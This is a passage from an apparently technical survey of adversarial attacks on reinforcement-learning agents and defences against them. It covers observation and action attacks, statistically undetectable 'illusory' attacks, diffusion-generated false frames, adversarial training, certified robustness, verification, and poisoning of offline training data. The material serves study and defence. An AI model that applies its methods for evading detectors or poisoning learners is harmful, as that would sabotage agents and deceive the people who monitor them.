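An attacker who controls the link between the agent and its motors can replace the actions directly. Sun and colleagues point out that altering observations and altering actions both amount to replacing the agent's policy. A director trained for PA-AD can therefore also guide an attack on actions. But a false observation can only produce behaviour that the network would show for some permitted input, while an attacker with full control of the actions can choose any behaviour.

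An attacker with full control of the agent's actions doesn't need to deceive the agent and only has to solve the original task with the rewards reversed. If the attacker can alter only some actions, or alter them only slightly, the agent still observes the true state after each step, unlike an agent whose observations are false, so it can detect that something went wrong and correct it.

### Keeping observations consistent

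A planning attacker can also make an attack harder to detect. An agent's observations form a sequence, so a detector can check whether each one plausibly follows from those before it. If a ball jumps across the screen between two frames, something is wrong even if both frames look normal.

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, designed attacks that take this into account. Let ρ be the distribution of the sequences of observations and actions that the victim experiences without an attack, and ρ_ν the distribution under adversary ν. The adversary minimises the victim's expected return subject to

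KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ ε

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how easily a statistical test can tell two distributions apart. Here ε limits how detectable the attack is, not how much it changes each observation. If ε = 0, the attack is a *perfect illusory attack*, and no test on the victim's observations and actions can do better than guessing.

The paper's simplest example has one step and two possible states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The victim must choose the right action for its state, and without an attack its expected return is 1. An ordinary adversary always shows it the wrong state, which reduces the return to 0. But the victim now sees the rarer state two-thirds of the time, so over many episodes it could detect the change.

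A perfect illusory attack always shows the victim the wrong state when the rarer state occurs, and does so half the time when the more common one occurs. The victim sees the rarer state with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack. If the right action earns 2 in the rarer state and 1/2 in the more common one, and a wrong action earns nothing, the victim's expected return is 1/6. In this example, the attacker gives up only a sixth of the possible damage to be undetectable.

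In longer tasks, the adversary has to keep track of what it has already shown the victim, because each false observation limits what can plausibly come next. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained such adversaries by reinforcement learning, with a penalty on the KL divergence that rises whenever the divergence exceeds the limit. These attacks were significantly harder to detect automatically than earlier ones, and a small study suggested that they were also harder for people to spot.

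The guarantee covers only the information in the definition. The victim must not see its true rewards during the attack, because a run of unexpectedly low rewards would reveal the attack. A second sensor that the attacker doesn't control could also reveal it. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore recommend protecting hardware and whole systems as well as building better detectors.

### Changing what an image means

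Sun, Liu and colleagues say in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that illusory attacks don't scale to images. Their own attack, SHIFT, published in November 2025, is designed for images. They argue that adding small amounts of noise has a basic limitation, because it doesn't change what the picture shows. Even with changes of 15 brightness levels out of 255, pedestrians at a crossing are still in the picture, and a defence that removes the noise can recover them. SHIFT instead generates a realistic picture of a different situation.

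The attack uses a diffusion model, as Diffusion Policy does, but to generate pictures instead of actions. The attacker trains the model on ordinary play to produce the next frame from the previous four frames and actions. During the attack, the attacker also steers each generation step towards a picture that will make the victim choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state, while keeping the picture similar to real frames.

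SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O generates each frame from the true history, and might show a driving agent the real street with the pedestrians removed. SHIFT-I generates each frame from the false history the agent has already seen, so it can build a consistent imaginary journey in which the car has already passed the crossing.

Sun and colleagues compared SHIFT with other attacks on an agent playing Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. The agent used a defence called DP-DQN, which cleans up its observations with a diffusion model. An ordinary DQN scores about 34 without an attack.

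| Attack on the defended agent | Share of actions changed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Noise against the preferred action, up to 15/255 | 7.3% | 29.4 |
| PA-AD, up to 15/255 | 10.3% | 29.0 |
| Rotating the image by one degree | 26.9% | 27.2 |
| SHIFT-O | 22.8% | 21.8 |
| SHIFT-I | 51.4% | 10.6 |

Rotating the image changed more actions than SHIFT-O did but lowered the agent's score less, so ranking these two attacks by the number of changed actions would put the less damaging one first.

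SHIFT can also attack selectively, at steps where the gap between the best and worst Q-values is unusually large. The results suggest that the 25% figure from 2017 doesn't hold everywhere. In the shooting game Doom, an undefended DQN scored 75 without an attack, −354 when SHIFT-O attacked every step, and 55 when SHIFT-O attacked a quarter of them. SHIFT-I was much more effective at that rate, lowering the score to −326. But between attacks, SHIFT-I still replaces real frames with generated ones to keep the sequence consistent, though it doesn't use them to steer the agent towards bad actions. It therefore replaces more than a quarter of the frames.

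SHIFT needs a lot of access, because the attacker has to see the true state in real time, know the victim's policy and defences, and replace whole images before the agent receives them. Unlike FGSM, it exploits the agent's reliance on its camera, so a less sensitive network wouldn't solve the problem. Any driver would carry on if the pedestrians disappeared from view, and a classifier that reported an empty street would be describing the altered image correctly.

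Sun and colleagues describe a trade-off among changing the meaning of an image, staying consistent with what the agent has already seen, and staying close to the true scene. Small-norm noise stays consistent and close to the true scene but doesn't change the meaning. SHIFT-O changes the meaning and keeps most of the true scene, but objects can vanish abruptly from one frame to the next. SHIFT-I avoids these jumps but drifts so far from the true scene that a single true frame could expose the attack.

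## Do defences built for classifiers protect agents?

Some classifier defences protect agents, but usually only after researchers have redesigned them for the agent's task. Training on attacked inputs, the standard defence for classifiers, made several early agents worse, and some common input filters do more harm than the attacks they are meant to stop.

### Training on attacked observations

In adversarial training, the learner computes an adversarial example for the current model at each step and trains on it with the original label. An altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the label stays correct. The learner often computes these examples with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats FGSM in small steps and, after each one, moves the input back within the perturbation budget if it has exceeded it.

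A DQN can be trained on attacked inputs by adding them to its replay memory, as Behzadan and Munir did in 2017. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes their method as periodically adding perturbed states chosen to maximise the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to +21, this raised the score under attack from −21 to −5, according to Zhang and colleagues (2020).

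Even that gain depended on the attack. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent with half its frames attacked, and it scored −21 against ten-step PGD, the same as an agent with no defence. Its score without an attack also fell, from 21 to about 10. The results were worse for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly in small increments. Hopper normally scored 3,168, but it scored only 174 after training with half its steps attacked and 6 after training with all of them attacked.

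One likely reason is that the agent has no labels and trains on its own value estimates, so a perturbation that distorts those estimates also distorts the training target. The agent also has to gather its data while under attack. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* points out that if the attack is too strong, the agent may never earn the rewards it needs to learn from, or may get stuck in a poor part of the environment. If the attack is too weak, the agent learns nothing useful about resisting it.

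### Penalising changes in behaviour

Zhang and colleagues' defence adds a penalty to the training loss and leaves the agent's experience unchanged. The penalty follows from the bound αd in the previous section. Training can't change α, but it can reduce d, the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at a true state s and at a permitted false state ŝ.

The maximum over all states is impractical to compute, so the penalty adds up the worst change at each state in a batch of experience. Total variation distance is also awkward for most distributions. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues use the fact that it is at most √(D_KL/2), where D_KL is the KL divergence, and penalise the divergence instead. If the policy draws its actions from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and fixed covariance C, the penalty is

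½ Σ_s max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

This measures how far a false observation can move the average action, relative to the policy's usual randomness.

For a DQN, the distance is 0 if the top-rated action stays the same and 1 if it changes, which gives training no slope to follow. The penalty therefore uses the Q-values:

Σ_s max{ max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} max_{a ≠ a*} [Q(ŝ,a) − Q(ŝ,a*)], −c }

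Here a* is the agent's preferred action in the true state. The penalty stops falling once a* scores at least c higher than every other action in every permitted false state.

Both formulas require finding the worst ŝ. One option is a gradient search with added noise. Another is *convex relaxation*, which calculates outer limits on the network's output across B(s). These limits are wider than the true range, but reducing them is guaranteed to also limit the true worst case.

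Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the DQN penalty is nearly the same as a classifier defence, with a* in place of the correct label. Because a* is the agent's own choice, the penalty makes the agent consistent whether or not that choice was good.

The table gives their Atari results for an attacker who can change each pixel by one brightness level out of 255. Each cell shows the score without an attack, then the score under ten-step PGD.

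| Game | Ordinary DQN | Trained on attacked frames | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 10 / −21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway | 34 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 30 / 30 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 / 56 | 1,126 / 9 | 1,235 / 1,232 |

Increasing the attack to 50 steps did no further damage to the agents trained with the penalty. On Humanoid, a simulated robot with 376 numbers in its observation, the penalty even raised the score without an attack from 5,271 to 6,624, and it raised the lowest score under five attacks from 884 to 6,074.

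The method is still in use. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) combines it with attacked training inputs and a second smoothness penalty, and releases the version of the policy that performs best under attack in held-out tests. The training attacks target a frozen copy of an ordinary policy, so they don't change as the agent learns.

### Training against a learned adversary

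The penalty does not discourage risky plans, the weakness shown by the grid example in the previous section. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo et al., 2025) gives the example of a valley with two bridges, one short and narrow, the other longer and wider. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one is better in fog. Because the penalty only compares actions at similar observations, it gives the agent no reason to switch bridges.

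To change the plan, the agent has to experience how much reward an attack would take away. Zhang and colleagues (2021) did this by training the agent against a learned adversary. The adversary learns to reduce the agent's reward while the agent's policy stays fixed, then the agent learns to cope while the adversary stays fixed, and the cycle repeats. They call this alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA).

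Against a fixed adversary, the agent faces a partially observable task in which past observations help it work out its true state. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried policies with memory, using a recurrent network called an LSTM.

Each agent faced six kinds of attack, including attacks by 100 to 200 separately trained adversaries. Results vary between training runs, so the table reports the agent with median robustness out of 21 trained with each method. It gives that agent's score without an attack, then its lowest score under any attack.

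| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Penalty only | Alternating training only | Alternating training, memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 2,559 / 976 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

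On every robot, alternating training alone did worse under attack than the penalty, and it barely helped on Ant. The combination did best on all four robots, which supports the view that agents have two separate weaknesses, an oversensitive network and a risky plan. Memory helped little without an adversary in training, and an Ant agent with an LSTM and ordinary training still fell to −513 under attack.

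The penalty also lowered normal scores, halving HalfCheetah's. On Hopper, Zhang and colleagues tried stronger penalties, but no setting produced agents that matched those from alternating training, and the strongest reduced the normal score to 1,436.

Alternating training takes many environment steps because the adversary must be trained there too. Zhang and colleagues used 5 million steps for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO (Ant took 10 million with either method). On Atari, the adversary's task can be harder than the agent's.

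### Estimating the worst case without an adversary

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that directly estimates how much harm an attack could do, which avoids training an adversary. An attacker who alters observations affects the world only through the agent's actions, so it is enough to know which actions the attacker could cause in each state, without finding the images that would cause them.

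Call this set A_adv(s). Their method, WocaR-RL, trains a second value network, Q_worst, to satisfy

Q_worst(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) min_{a′ ∈ A_adv(s′)} Q_worst(s′,a′)

This resembles ordinary Q-learning, except that the attacker picks the next action from those it can cause, whereas Q-learning takes the best available action. Liang and colleagues proved that the solution is the policy's value under the strongest attack. In practice, they use convex relaxation to find A_adv, the set of actions the attacker can cause. The set found this way may include actions that no permitted perturbation would cause, so the exact solution with that larger set may underestimate the policy's value under the strongest attack. The network learns from stored experience and needs no extra steps in the environment.

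The agent then trains to raise both its ordinary value and its worst-case value. WocaR-RL keeps the penalty on changes in behaviour, but weights each state by the gap between that state's best and worst Q-values.

An ordinary DQN scored 102 in BankHeist under PA-AD, the director-and-actor attack, with changes of up to three brightness levels. The 2020 penalty raised that to 489 and WocaR-RL to 754, though the two defences scored nearly the same without an attack (1,245 and 1,220). In Pong, they scored 18.7 and 19.7 under attack. Training on Atari took about 18 hours with WocaR-RL and 35 with the penalty. On three of the walking robots, WocaR-RL took about half the steps and time of alternating training, but the saving on Ant was smaller.

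Liang and colleagues also compared how the defended robots moved. A Walker2d robot trained in alternation with PA-AD learned to hop on one leg, which they suggest may be overfitting to one attacker. The one trained with WocaR-RL lowered its body, which would plausibly help against many kinds of disturbance.

Later work extends the idea to other training algorithms. Nakanishi and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy and a softened version of the budget, the adversary's value function is the negative of the agent's, so an agent that already estimates its value under attack doesn't need a separately trained adversary. This lets their method work with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for continuous actions that learns from stored experience.

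*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026) uses a less computationally demanding approximation to keep small drones apart when someone interferes with their GPS. It treats the value function as linear near each state, which gives a formula for the worst false position. FGSM also relies on a linear approximation, but here the gradient is of the agent's long-term value.

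### Keeping the task learnable

All of these methods need a perturbation budget, and the same budget can be harmless in one state and overwhelming in another. *Reward-Preserving Attacks*, from January 2026, also uses a narrow bridge as its example. If there is another route, strong attacks near the bridge are useful because the agent learns to avoid it. If the bridge is the only route, the same attacks make the task impossible and the agent learns nothing.

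The proposed solution is to limit the damage to what the agent could still achieve. Let Q* be the best achievable value without an attack, and Q*_worst the best achievable against the strongest attack in the budget. An attack preserves a share p of the reward if the best policy adapted to it can still achieve

Q*_attacked(s,a) ≥ Q*_worst(s,a) + p [Q*(s,a) − Q*_worst(s,a)]

Suppose the best policy earns 100 from some state without an attack and 20 under the strongest attack. With p = 0.6, the attacker may use only perturbations that still allow a return of at least 68.

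Nobody knows the optimal policies in a realistic task, so the algorithm uses a slowly updated copy of the agent instead. A network estimates this copy's return at each attack strength, and the algorithm finds the greatest strength that meets the condition. It samples most of its attacks from below that limit and a few from above it, so that the network also learns how stronger attacks affect the return.

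The experiments took a trained HalfCheetah agent and trained it for another 30 million steps. Agents trained at a single attack strength did well against that strength but poorly against much weaker or stronger ones. Training with random strengths gave broader protection, and reward-preserving training with p = 0.6 did better still, both with and without an attack. This is early evidence for the idea, since the experiments covered one robot, three training runs per setting, and only attacks on observations.

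### Acting cautiously after training

An agent can also defend itself when it acts by using its own history, which a classifier labelling separate photographs doesn't have. In 2024, Sun and Zheng proposed an agent that keeps a list of the true states it could be in. After each observation, the agent removes the states too far from that observation to have produced it, then chooses the action with the best worst-case Q-value over the remaining states. After acting, it replaces those states with the ones that could follow.

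Sun and Zheng's method uses this worst-case reasoning both to set the training target and to choose actions. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested the two uses separately and found that most of the protection came from the choice of action (*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*).

Their main test was a grid of 25 squares containing gold and a bomb, where the attacker could report a neighbouring square instead of the true one. They trained 500 agents and scored each by its lowest return across 21 trained attackers and a run with no attack. For agents that had also learned with worst-case targets, the cautious rule beat the ordinary one in 89.6% of cases. Another group gathered data under attack but learned and acted in the ordinary way. These agents averaged −950, compared with −969 for agents with no defence, so exposure to attacks during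 training again made very little difference.

The cautious rule performed very badly when there was no attacker. Ordinary agents scored about +7, while those using the full method averaged −687. These agents usually couldn't narrow their position to fewer than three or four squares, and if one of those was next to the bomb, the safest-looking action often made no progress. About 70% of their episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect the problem is that an error of one square is large on such a small map. In a continuous version of the grid, the average loss was small.

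In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 steps, the rule did not have this drawback. It kept an ordinary trained network's score at 500 under random noise and under an attack that tried 32 random perturbations per step. Without the rule, the same network scored about 291 under the noise and 300 under the attack. The rule made each decision take about 34 times as long, but that was still only 1.14 milliseconds. A bigger obstacle is that the agent needs to know the attacker's budget, and the CartPole version also needs an exact model of the physics.

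### Filtering and detection

The easiest defences to add put a filter between the sensors and an existing policy. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested seven of these filters on DQN, PPO and SAC agents in two environments. These were LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game with eight numbers in each observation, and Highway, a driving simulation with 25. The study combined six agents with four attack settings (no attack, FGSM, PGD, and JSMA, which changes only the most influential numbers) and eight defence settings (the seven filters and no defence). It ran each of the resulting 192 configurations for 600 episodes.

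Several filters come from image classification. *Feature squeezing* rounds each number to one of 16 levels to try to remove the perturbation. Other filters use the sequence of observations. *Temporal smoothing* averages the last three, and *median smoothing* takes the median of the last five. *Outlier clipping* pulls extreme values back towards the normal range. A *detector* compares each observation with recent ones and replaces suspicious ones with the last observation it accepted.

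The table gives each agent's return, averaged over perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.05, as a fraction of its return with no attack or defence. Negative numbers mean the return itself was negative.

| Agent and attack | No defence | Temporal smoothing | Median smoothing | Feature squeezing | Outlier clipping | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.794 | 0.547 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
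| LunarLander SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.656 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| Highway DQN, FGSM | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.953 | 0.933 | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| Highway SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.546 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

On LunarLander, temporal smoothing recovered part of the performance the SAC agent had lost, but clipping and detection did far more harm than either attack. Feature squeezing also made things worse, perhaps because 16 levels are too few to represent a lander's speed and angle, even though rounding pixel brightness rarely hides what a photograph shows. The detector may have raised false alarms because an agent's observations keep changing even without an attack, a problem Behzadan and Munir described for training data. After a false alarm, the agent steers by an out-of-date observation.

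Mohan and colleagues describe temporal smoothing as consistently strong, but their Highway results don't support that. The attacks hardly affected the SAC driver, but smoothing cut its score by almost half. Smoothing averages recent observations, so the agent's input lags behind the present, which could matter more in traffic than in a landing task.

The PPO agents provide little evidence about whether the defences work. The LunarLander agent was so weak that some attacks improved its score. The Highway agent scored exactly 1.000 under every combination of attack and defence, even with the filters that badly degraded the SAC driver's performance, but a policy that ignored its observations would also score the same under every combination.

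None of the attacks in this benchmark was designed with the filter in mind, and none came from a trained adversary. An attacker who knows about temporal smoothing can push every observation in the same direction, as the single-pattern attack on Atari already does. Smoothing would not weaken that attack, because averaging three frames with the same pattern added leaves the whole pattern in place. Illusory attacks pose the equivalent problem for detectors, because they keep the sequence of observations statistically normal.

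## Can an agent's robustness be proved?

Researchers can prove that an agent's return will stay above a stated level under every attack within a given budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet. They call such a proof a *certificate*. So far, the guaranteed levels are useful only for small budgets and short tasks. The best-known method was developed for classifiers, and its proof needed substantial changes before it applied to agents.

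### Randomised smoothing for classifiers

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one with a certificate. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer cannot change if the attacker's perturbation has an ℓ2 norm (ordinary length) below

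R = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Here p_A is the probability of the most common answer and p_B is the probability of the second most common. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

Suppose σ = 0.5, with brightness again measured from 0 to 1, and 90% of the noisy copies are classified as "stop sign" and 10% as "speed limit". Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. An attacker could change 1,000 pixel values by five brightness levels each, and the answer would still be "stop sign".

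The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original image and one around the altered image. The clouds have the same shape and overlap heavily if the perturbation δ is small relative to σ. Among classifiers that label 90% of the original cloud "stop sign", the one that gives that label least often in the altered cloud has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Even that classifier labels a noisy copy of the altered image "stop sign" with probability Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half until ‖δ‖ reaches 0.64.

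The argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so it applies to networks of any size. But the noise reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier that was 67% accurate without an attack. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, using a classifier that was 44% accurate without an attack.

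### Why the proof fails for agents

The smoothing proof for classifiers does not hold for an agent if we simply add noise to each observation and treat the whole episode as one long input. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) explain why with a two-step example in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. At the first step, the agent acts on a noisy observation, and its action may reveal something about the noise. The adversary can then choose the second perturbation based on the first noise, for example by pushing the observation up if that noise was positive and down if it was negative. As a result, the distribution of the attacked observations is no longer a shifted copy of the original distribution, as the proof requires.

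Their solution is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma for adversaries that adapt. The attacker has one budget B for the whole episode and can divide it among the steps in any way, provided that

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖²) ≤ B

The proof first shows that the adversary gains nothing by randomising, because some fixed set of choices does at least as well as the average over random ones. It then works backwards through the episode. Once the earlier steps are fixed, the remaining noise is the same in every direction, so in the worst case only the size of the remaining perturbation matters. The proof can therefore move the budget for the last attacked step into the step before it, and repeat this until the whole budget falls on a single number in the first observation. What remains is an ordinary shift of size B. If the smoothed agent achieves some result with probability p when there is no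 attack, then under any attack within the budget it does so with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

This guarantee has the same formula as the one for a classifier. Kumar and colleagues also proved that it cannot be improved without further assumptions about the task, and their worst case is a game that lasts one step. In a particular longer game, an adversary that adapts may do more harm than one that doesn't, but the guarantee already accounts for the extra harm.

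The table applies the formula to an agent that either wins or loses.

| Win rate with noise, no attack | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 63% | 25% |
| 90% | 78% | 61% | 24% | 4% |

For games with more than two possible scores, the same bound applies to the chance of reaching each score, and combining these bounds gives a lower bound on the expected return. In practice, the defender estimates the chances from 10,000 noisy episodes, and the certificate holds with 95% confidence.

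### Guaranteed and actual returns

Kumar and colleagues tested agents on four tasks: CartPole, Mountain Car (driving an underpowered car up a hill), 250 steps of Freeway, and a version of Pong that ends after one point. In Pong and CartPole, the return they could guarantee against every attack was higher than the return undefended agents achieved under one actual attack.

The smoothed agents did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed, and Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the bound was loose or their attack was weak. Smoothed agents are hard to attack because each action depends on a single random draw of noise, which the attacker can't predict. A smoothed classifier averages over many draws, so its answer is more predictable.

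These budgets are small compared with those of the attacks described earlier. An FGSM attack with ε = 0.001 moves one 84 × 84 frame by an ℓ2 distance of 0.084. A one-point game of Pong lasts roughly 100 steps, so attacking every step takes a budget of about 0.84. With σ = 0.1, that is 8.4σ, and the guaranteed win rate is practically zero even for an agent that wins 99% of its noisy games. The certificate can't show that such an agent withstands the attack, though it might well do so, because the noise it has learned to handle is 100 times larger than the change to each pixel.

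The problem is worse in longer games, and for a full game of Pong, played to 21 points, the method gave no useful guarantee. The proof has to allow for tasks in which one perturbation affects every later reward. In Pong, each point is nearly independent of the ones before, so an attacker who wants to lower the average score has to keep attacking. The budget needed therefore grows with the square root of the number of points, but the amount of noise the agent can tolerate doesn't grow with the number of points.

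Better training can raise the guarantees. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) trained DQN agents to widen the gap between their best and second-best Q-values under noise. Adding this goal directly to ordinary training made the agents overestimate their Q-values, so a separate network learned the task in the usual way and the agent imitated its choices. In one version of CartPole, the method doubled the certified return for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. The gains on Atari were smaller, and training took about twice as long in most of the environments.

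These agents also did better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. Wang and colleagues point out that their attacks used the budget from the first step onwards instead of saving it for the steps where it would do the most harm. The worst possible attack would therefore probably leave a return between the certified and measured values.

An agent's average return can also be high even if a few episodes go disastrously. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* certifies an exponential utility instead of the average, which can give low-return episodes extra weight. Training agents to avoid risk generally improved the certified bounds, especially against stronger perturbations, but too much caution eventually made them worse.

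### Certifying actions one at a time

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies single actions separately from the total reward. For single actions, the agent averages its Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. The certified radius has the same form as for a classifier, but uses Q-values rescaled between 0 and 1 instead of probabilities.

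This rescaling can make the radius very small. If Q-values range from 0 to 10 and the two best actions score 6 and 5.5, the radius is about 0.06σ, compared with 1.28σ for the stop sign. Q-values are often this close when the agent can make up for a poor action at the next step. The certificate can therefore be weakest in states where changing the action would do little harm.

Certifying most of the actions doesn't protect the return either. If the attacker changes a single action, the agent may enter states for which nobody has calculated a radius, and the guarantees for later actions no longer apply. Even a certificate for every action guarantees only that the attack won't change what the agent does, and the policy may cause an accident without being attacked.

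CROP has two ways to certify the total reward. One lists every action the attacker could cause in each state, follows all the resulting paths, and reports the lowest return among them. The number of paths can grow exponentially, and two possible actions at each of 20 steps already give over a million. The search also works only in deterministic environments. Where it is feasible, it can be very precise. For some agents, the guaranteed return equalled the return under a PGD attack across a wide range of perturbation sizes. In Pong, however, it gave non-zero guarantees only for small perturbations.

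CROP's other method smooths the whole episode, as policy smoothing does, but gives the attacker a budget of ε at every step. Over H steps, this amounts to a total budget of ε√H. If ε is a tenth of σ, the median return under attack in a 100-step episode is at least the 16th percentile of the noisy returns without an attack. For a 400-step episode, the guarantee falls to the 2nd percentile.

Wu and colleagues used CROP to compare nine training methods. Training with the penalty on changes in behaviour, described in the previous section, gave the largest certified radii in Pong, while another method, RadialRL, did best in Freeway. Some agents with the same score under attack had very different certificates, so two agents that do equally well in a test may not be equally easy to certify.

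### Certificates against poisoned data

A different proof covers poisoning of offline data and needed fewer changes from the classifier version. In *COPA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) adapted a classifier defence that splits the training data into separate parts. COPA assigns each logged episode to one of up to 50 parts, using a rule that depends only on that episode. It trains a policy on each part, and the policies vote on every action.

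Adding or removing one episode affects only one part, so it changes at most one policy. That policy can switch its vote from the leading action to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two, so K such changes can't alter the result if the lead is greater than 2K. If 35 of 50 policies vote to brake, 10 to steer left and 5 to steer right, the lead is 25 and the decision stays the same after up to 12 additions or removals. Replacing an episode counts as one removal and one addition, so the decision also stays the same after up to six replacements.

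Votes can be close in a few critical states, such as when the ball nears the paddle in Pong. COPA can therefore also add up the votes from the last few states. This improved the guarantees in Freeway, where the right action tends to stay the same for several steps, but often made them worse in Breakout and a driving simulation. Combining votes across states also makes it NP-complete to work out exactly which actions an attacker could cause. Wu and colleagues therefore used a larger set that is easier to compute, which gives a valid but looser lower bound on the return. Certifying the return again requires searching through possible paths in a deterministic environment.

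Splitting the log into more parts generally gave stronger guarantees, but left each policy with less data to learn from. The proof requires the log to be fixed, because if the policies chose actions together while still gathering data, one poisoned policy could affect what the others learned.

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead adds noise during training and derives its guarantees from differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result. It also covers continuous actions. On HalfCheetah, the average return fell from 96.5 with ordinary training to 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 as more noise was added. For the same guaranteed return, the method tolerated about ten times as many altered single steps as altered episodes. An episode has about 1,000 steps, so the guarantee for whole episodes covers roughly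 100 times as much altered data, provided the changes are confined to a few episodes.

### Formal verification

Smoothing gives a guarantee only for the policy with noise added, and that guarantee holds only with high confidence. Formal verification can prove facts about the original network with certainty. The user specifies a set of observations and a set of forbidden actions, and a program checks whether any of those observations leads to a forbidden action. For example, the user might require that a robot never drives forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if its sensor readings are off by any amount up to some limit.

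*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes two main approaches to verifying a policy. Exact solvers search for a counterexample, but the problem is NP-hard and the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Faster tools compute bounds on the network's output with methods such as convex relaxation, and split the set of observations into smaller pieces if the bounds are too wide to settle the question.

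Some tools also map the unsafe region, which is the set of all observations that lead to a forbidden action. The table compares PREMAP, which makes no errors in the region it reports, with RF-ProVe, which uses sampling and allows an error of up to 0.3%. VCAS is an aircraft collision-avoidance task, and Dubin's rejoin involves aircraft flying in formation.

| Task | PREMAP: unsafe region found | PREMAP: time | RF-ProVe: unsafe region found | RF-ProVe: time |
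|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8% | 12.8 s | 90.5% | 0.3 s |
| CartPole | 75.5% | 32 s | 76.8% | 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | 75.1% | 85 s | 75.6% | 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | 78.7% | 656 s | 90.1% | 66 s |

An exact method found the whole unsafe region for VCAS, but it took almost two hours (6,352 seconds). The policies in these comparisons are simple, fully connected networks that choose from a list of actions.

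Each of these checks covers a single decision. To verify a whole episode, the program also needs a model of the environment. It calculates which states the agent could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. Each set is slightly too large, and the excess builds up until the program can no longer rule out an accident. Marzari and colleagues note that this kind of verification has no standard benchmarks.

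Control theory offers an alternative, a *barrier function* that checks each proposed action and blocks any that would take the system out of a safe set of states. With a known model of the system, this can guarantee safety over long periods. If the barrier function is a neural network learned from data, someone has to verify it too.

Verifying policies with memory remains an open problem because their actions depend on everything they have observed, and it is hard to determine which internal states can occur. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, pose a further difficulty because many verification tools are designed for piecewise-linear networks, and a transformer's attention mechanism isn't piecewise linear.

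## How does data poisoning change when the learner gathers its own data?

When a learner gathers its own data, an attacker can often control what it learns by altering a tiny share of that data, and the share shrinks as training goes on. This is because the learner soon stops trying the actions whose rewards the attacker would have to falsify. With a fixed dataset, the attacker has to alter roughly the same share regardless of the dataset's size.

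### Logged rewards

Offline reinforcement learning is the closest case to poisoning a classifier. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, attacked learners that work from a fixed log of states, actions, rewards and next states. The learner estimates the transition probabilities and average rewards from the log, then computes the best policy for the estimated MDP. The attacker knows the log and the learner's method, but may change only the rewards, and wants the learner to adopt a target policy π†. For a task with finitely many states and actions, the attacker solves

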